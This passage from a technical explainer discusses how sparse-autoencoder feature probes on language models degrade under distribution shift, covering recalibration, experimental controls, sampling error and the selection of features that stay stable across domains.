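Recalibrating means refitting the constant and perhaps the scale of the logistic regression while keeping the same features. The odds of a positive were 1 to 1 in feature A's old data and are 1 to 9 in the new data, so subtracting ln 9, or about 2.2, from the probe's score corrects its probabilities. A text on which A fires then gets a probability of 64% instead of 94%.

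That correction calibrates the probabilities but doesn't restore the earlier precision. A user who needs 94% precision has to add other evidence or, if the feature activates more strongly on true positives than on false positives, raise the activation threshold.

If a feature's firing rates on positives and negatives haven't changed, the new share of positives can be calculated from its overall firing rate alone. For feature A, this gives (12.5 − 5) / (80 − 5) = 10%, which is correct. The same formula also gives 10% for the feature that fires on 20% of positives, but the true share there is 50%. Checking whether the rates have changed requires a few labels.

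The result in the last row of the table has several possible causes, and testing them in order takes the least work. The first step is to search the SAE for another feature that separates the classes in the new domain, using half of the new labels to find it and the other half to confirm it. Heindrich and colleagues found such features on each of their answerability datasets.

If no feature or small group of features works, the next step is to refit a dense probe on the new labels, as in the retraining test from the first section. If the probe does well, it makes sense to retrain the SAE. If the probe does badly, a new SAE at the same layer can't help, and the next thing to try is another layer. If dense probes fail at every layer, the model probably doesn't represent the distinction in a form that a simple probe can detect, or the new labels are unreliable.

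When the text changes, fine-tuning the existing SAE may work better than training a new one. Lim and colleagues compared both on three kinds of new text (recent web pages, financial filings and prompts meant to provoke false statements), with GPT-2 and the larger Pythia-1.4B. In three of the six comparisons, an SAE trained from scratch on 100 million tokens of the new text disturbed the model's predictions more than the old SAE did, whereas fine-tuning the old SAE on 5 million tokens never increased the disturbance. These results measure only prediction loss, which has been an unreliable guide to probe accuracy, so the probe needs testing after either method.

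Some systems try to choose the remedy automatically. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) compares recent inputs with a reference set, estimates the probabilities of three diagnoses (a change in the inputs, in the labelling rule, or in only one subgroup), and picks an action accordingly. It is designed to work with few or no immediate labels, but the examples above suggest that its diagnosis should stay provisional until some labels arrive.

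### Controls

A drop in a feature's AUC could come from the SAE, the model, the labels or the design of the comparison, and each possible cause needs its own control.

Domains often differ in their prompt template, the text wrapped around each example, as well as in the examples themselves. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) tested whether a signal that a model knows an entity carries over between kinds of entity, such as athletes, writers and cities. Probes transferred poorly to cities, but the city prompts also used a different template. When the study repeated the test with one neutral question, "What do you know about ...?", for both cities and writers, the drop on cities disappeared, so the template had caused it. Probes trained on cities still transferred less well to writers than the reverse, so the template did not explain all of the difference.

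In each domain, measuring the average, spread and AUC of the scores from a dense probe trained on raw activations shows whether the problem is specific to SAE features. If the probe loses about as much AUC as the feature, the model or the labels are more likely to be the cause than the SAE.

As a broader check, Lim and colleagues take the few directions with the most activation energy in the new text and measure the distance between the space they span and the one covered by the SAE's decoder. In a small artificial network, this distance and the reconstruction error rose together as the shift grew. But the distance doesn't measure usefulness directly. In a test on GPT-2 with a transcoder (a relative of the SAE that predicts a component's output from its input), rotating the decoder reduced the distance from 7.63 to 0, but a measure of how much the strongest features matter to the model's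 output also fell, from 0.74 to 0.44.

Training an SAE from a different random seed gives different features, as Sainsbury and colleagues found with patient records. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features reappeared across seeds when 64 could fire at once, and 56% when 128 could. When 256 could, almost none reappeared, even after training on up to a billion tokens.

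A finding about a single feature may hold only for one training run. Researchers can check this by training several SAEs, repeating the whole selection with each, and comparing summary figures, such as the best feature's AUC in the new domain or the share of selected features whose AUC drops by more than 0.1. Comparing "feature 512" in two SAEs makes no sense because the numbering is arbitrary.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reviews work that found that the features differ from seed to seed but span similar spaces. Changing the seed might therefore have little effect on a probe that uses all the features, but it could have a large effect on a probe that uses only one or 16 of them.

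Training several SAEs to see which features reappear takes a lot of compute. *Neighbor Crowding* instead uses a classifier to predict which features would reappear, based on six statistics of a single SAE. The classifier had an AUC of 0.869, compared with 0.610 for firing frequency alone, and worked almost as well on an SAE trained with another seed.

Features that reappear across seeds don't necessarily work across domains, though, and seed stability isn't always the best filter for good features. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for interpretable features in a model that predicts protein structure. Starting with features that were stable across seeds cut the number they had to examine per success by a factor of 4.4. A simpler filter, which kept features that fire precisely on one type of amino acid, did even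 better, partly because their automated judge favoured such features.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that partly random SAEs did about as well as trained ones on single-feature probes and trailed by only 3–8% on probes using the best five features. A drift study should run the same selection on random directions, with thresholds set so that each direction fires as often as a real feature. If the best random directions keep their AUC in the new domain as well as the SAE features do, training the SAE has not improved robustness.

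### Sampling error

Most SAE features fire rarely, so a test set large enough to evaluate a whole classifier can be far too small to evaluate one feature. Kantamneni and colleagues had 300 examples in each shifted dataset. A feature that fires on 1% of prompts should fire on about three of them. With three firings in 300, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0.2% to 2.9%.

A feature that normally fires on 1% of prompts has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of never firing in 300 prompts, even if nothing has changed. A sample of that size therefore barely distinguishes a feature that has gone completely silent in the new domain from one that is working normally. Detectors for rare things, such as weapons requests in ordinary traffic, are likely to have this problem.

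Testing many features at once produces many false alarms. An SAE with 131,000 features, each tested for drift at the 5% level, yields about 6,550 false alarms if no feature has drifted. The crudest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of about 0.0000004 per feature. With 300 prompts, a feature that normally fires on 1% of prompts would have to fire at least 16 times to be flagged, more than five times its normal rate. No drop in its rate could be flagged, because even a drop to zero has a 5% probability of occurring by chance. Detecting that the feature had stopped firing would take about 1,500 prompts.

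It's easier to test only the features the probe uses. Testing 16 features at the 5% level produces an average of 0.8 false alarms per check. After the correction, about 570 prompts are enough to show that a feature that normally fires on 1% of prompts has stopped firing. The remaining features can still help describe a shift, as they do in *LatentDiff*, as long as nobody treats each flag as a finding.

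Monitors generally detect drift more reliably with more data. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026), two monitoring tools detected a switch between collections of aerial images more often as batch size increased. But with a million texts from each domain, even a change from 42.5% to 42.7% is statistically significant, though it has no practical importance. Reports of drift should therefore give its size along with any significance test.

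Association measures have sampling error too, and it grows when the class mix becomes less balanced. With 150 positives and 150 negatives, feature A's AUC has a standard error of about 0.019. With 30 positives and 270 negatives, as in the new data, the standard error is about 0.037. If positives are rare, deliberately including more of them in the sample gives a more precise estimate of the AUC for the same labelling effort, since the AUC doesn't depend on the class mix.

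The sample size for estimating a firing rate is the number of independent texts. Tokens from one document share a topic and a style, so 30,000 tokens from 100 documents give a much less precise estimate than 30,000 tokens from separate documents would.

### Choosing features that hold across domains

One can try to choose features whose link with the label is already stable, rather than repair a probe after it fails. Heindrich and colleagues concluded that the field needs quantitative ways to predict which features will generalise.

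#### The worst domain decides

One such method uses several labelled domains from the start. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for SAE features in Gemma 2 that show whether the model knows facts about an entity. They used basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong.

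For each feature and each type, they computed the firing rate on known entities minus the rate on unknown ones, which is t − u in the AUC formula. They scored each feature by its lowest difference across the four types and picked the feature with the highest score. They excluded any feature that fired on more than 2% of randomly chosen tokens, so that the chosen feature would respond to entities rather than to text in general.

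Suppose feature P has differences of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 in three domains and feature Q has differences of 0.55, 0.50 and 0.50. P has the higher average, 0.63 against 0.52, but Q ranks first under this rule. Feature B from the table, with 0.75 in one domain and 0.05 in the other, would rank below feature A, with 0.75 in both.

The best features came from the middle layers, and overlap between languages in the language tests was also highest around the middle of the model. To check the result on unfamiliar material, Ferrando and colleagues tested the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff. As expected, the features for unknown entities fired more often on these titles, and the features for known entities fired less often.

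In a second experiment, they searched a chat model for a feature that predicts wrong answers, again keeping the one with the best worst-case score. It reached an AUC of 0.732 on held-out questions, but these covered the same entity types used to select it, so the result doesn't show how well the feature would work on a new type. A stricter test would leave one entity type out of the selection and measure the AUC on that type.

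The rule is also sensitive to noise, because the smallest domain tends to have the most erratic score. With 15 examples of each class and firing rates near one half, the difference t − u has a standard error of about 0.18, so the rule can eliminate a good feature by chance.

#### Domains have to disagree

Comparing two domains can reveal a spurious feature only if the feature's link with the label differs between them. If greetings by name predict legitimate mail equally well in offices and among students, comparing the two won't reveal that the toy filter's greeting feature is spurious.

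*Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) points out that unlabeled inputs can't distinguish invariant features, whose relation to the label is the same in every environment, from spurious ones, because both describe the input equally well. A classifier that uses only invariant features keeps its error rate when the mix of groups changes. But an SAE trains on inputs alone, so nothing in its training objective separates invariant features from spurious ones or favors either kind.

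*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) studies how to recover the invariant part from several labelled environments in a simplified linear setting. It requires the environments to differ along every spurious direction. Environments can differ greatly overall while some spurious directions barely change, and the data then give no sign that those directions are spurious. Two dissimilar domains may therefore be more useful than five similar ones.

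#### Repeated selection within one dataset

Stability selection is an older statistical method that guards against choices that depend on a few training examples. As *RobustModelMaker* (2026) describes it, one draws many random resamples of the training data, runs the feature selection on each and records how often every feature is chosen:

selection frequency of feature i = (number of resamples in which i is chosen) / (number of resamples)

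The usual rule keeps features with a selection frequency of at least 70%. A later version by Shah and Samworth uses pairs of non-overlapping halves of the data and gives an upper bound on the expected number of false selections. Excluded features may still be useful, since two features that carry the same signal may each be chosen half of the time and both fall below the threshold. This could easily happen to narrow SAE features that split one concept between them.

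Keeping only the features selected in most resamples would help exclude the chance matches described in the theory section, which are unlikely to recur that often. It can't help with spurious correlations, because every resample comes from the same source. For example, the greeting feature would be selected in almost every resample of the toy filter's training mail.

Drawing the samples from different domains fixes that. *Magnification-Invariant Image Classification via Domain Generalization and Stable Sparse Embedding Signatures* (2026) uses microscope images taken at several magnifications. It leaves out one magnification at a time, fits an L1-penalized logistic regression to the rest, and compares the sets of selected features. A high overlap suggests that the selection doesn't depend on any one magnification. Its features are entries of an image embedding, but the same design would work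 for an SAE code.

Low overlap between the feature sets selected in two domains may overstate drift. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, two ways of selecting features from the same prompts gave summary scores that correlated at 0.986, but the selected sets had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.698. Part of any mismatch between domains may therefore come from near-ties between features, which don't hurt the probe's performance.

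Another option is to control the share of false discoveries directly. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used knockoffs, artificial copies of the features that imitate their correlations with one another but have no link of their own with the label. The method selects a feature only if it predicts the label better than its copy by a clear margin. Among 512 very active features of Pythia-70M, it selected 129 for classifying sentiment. The target was an average of at most 10% false selections, or about 13 of the 129.

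The guarantee relies on a model of how the features are distributed. Enkhbayar approximated this with a normal distribution, which fits SAE features poorly because most of their values are zero. The method also controls false links only within one dataset, so the links it finds may not hold in another.

#### Removing features that identify the domain

The reverse approach is to delete features that indicate where an input came from. *EXPOSE* (Witte, Lennartz et al., 2026) applied it to microscope images of prostate tissue, which vary with the scanner and tissue preparation, to predict whether the cancer would return within five years. The researchers trained an SAE with 3,840 features on the activations of a pathology model, then fitted a linear classifier to tell two scanning set-ups apart. They set the features with the largest positive weights to zero and trained a relapse classifier on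 what was left, using images from only one set-up.

The two set-ups contained images of the same tissue samples, so the class mix was the same in both and any difference between them comes from the scanning. If the set-ups had contained different patients, a feature like A could have differed between domains only because relapse was more common in one of them, and the procedure would have deleted a good feature.

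The table shows the relapse classifier's AUC, averaged over the two set-ups that the SAE had seen and over four that it hadn't.

| Classifier input | Familiar set-ups | New set-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 0.684 | 0.614 |
| All SAE features | 0.693 | 0.609 |
| SAE features, 256 removed | 0.696 | 0.610 |
| SAE features, 3,500 removed | 0.692 | 0.622 |

On new set-ups, the SAE classifier beat raw activations only after Witte and colleagues removed 3,500 of its 3,840 features, and then by 0.008 AUC. It was ahead on three of the four set-ups and behind by about 0.02 on the fourth. They also removed random features for comparison, which had little effect until about 1,000 were gone. For that comparison, however, they measured whether images cluster by outcome or by set-up, not how well the classifier predicts relapse. Part of the AUC gain could therefore come from having only 340 features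 left, regardless of which ones.

Choosing how many features to remove is harder. Removing 256 worked best on familiar set-ups, so someone with labels from only those set-ups would pick that number. On the new set-ups, removing 256 gives an AUC of 0.610, slightly worse than using the raw activations.
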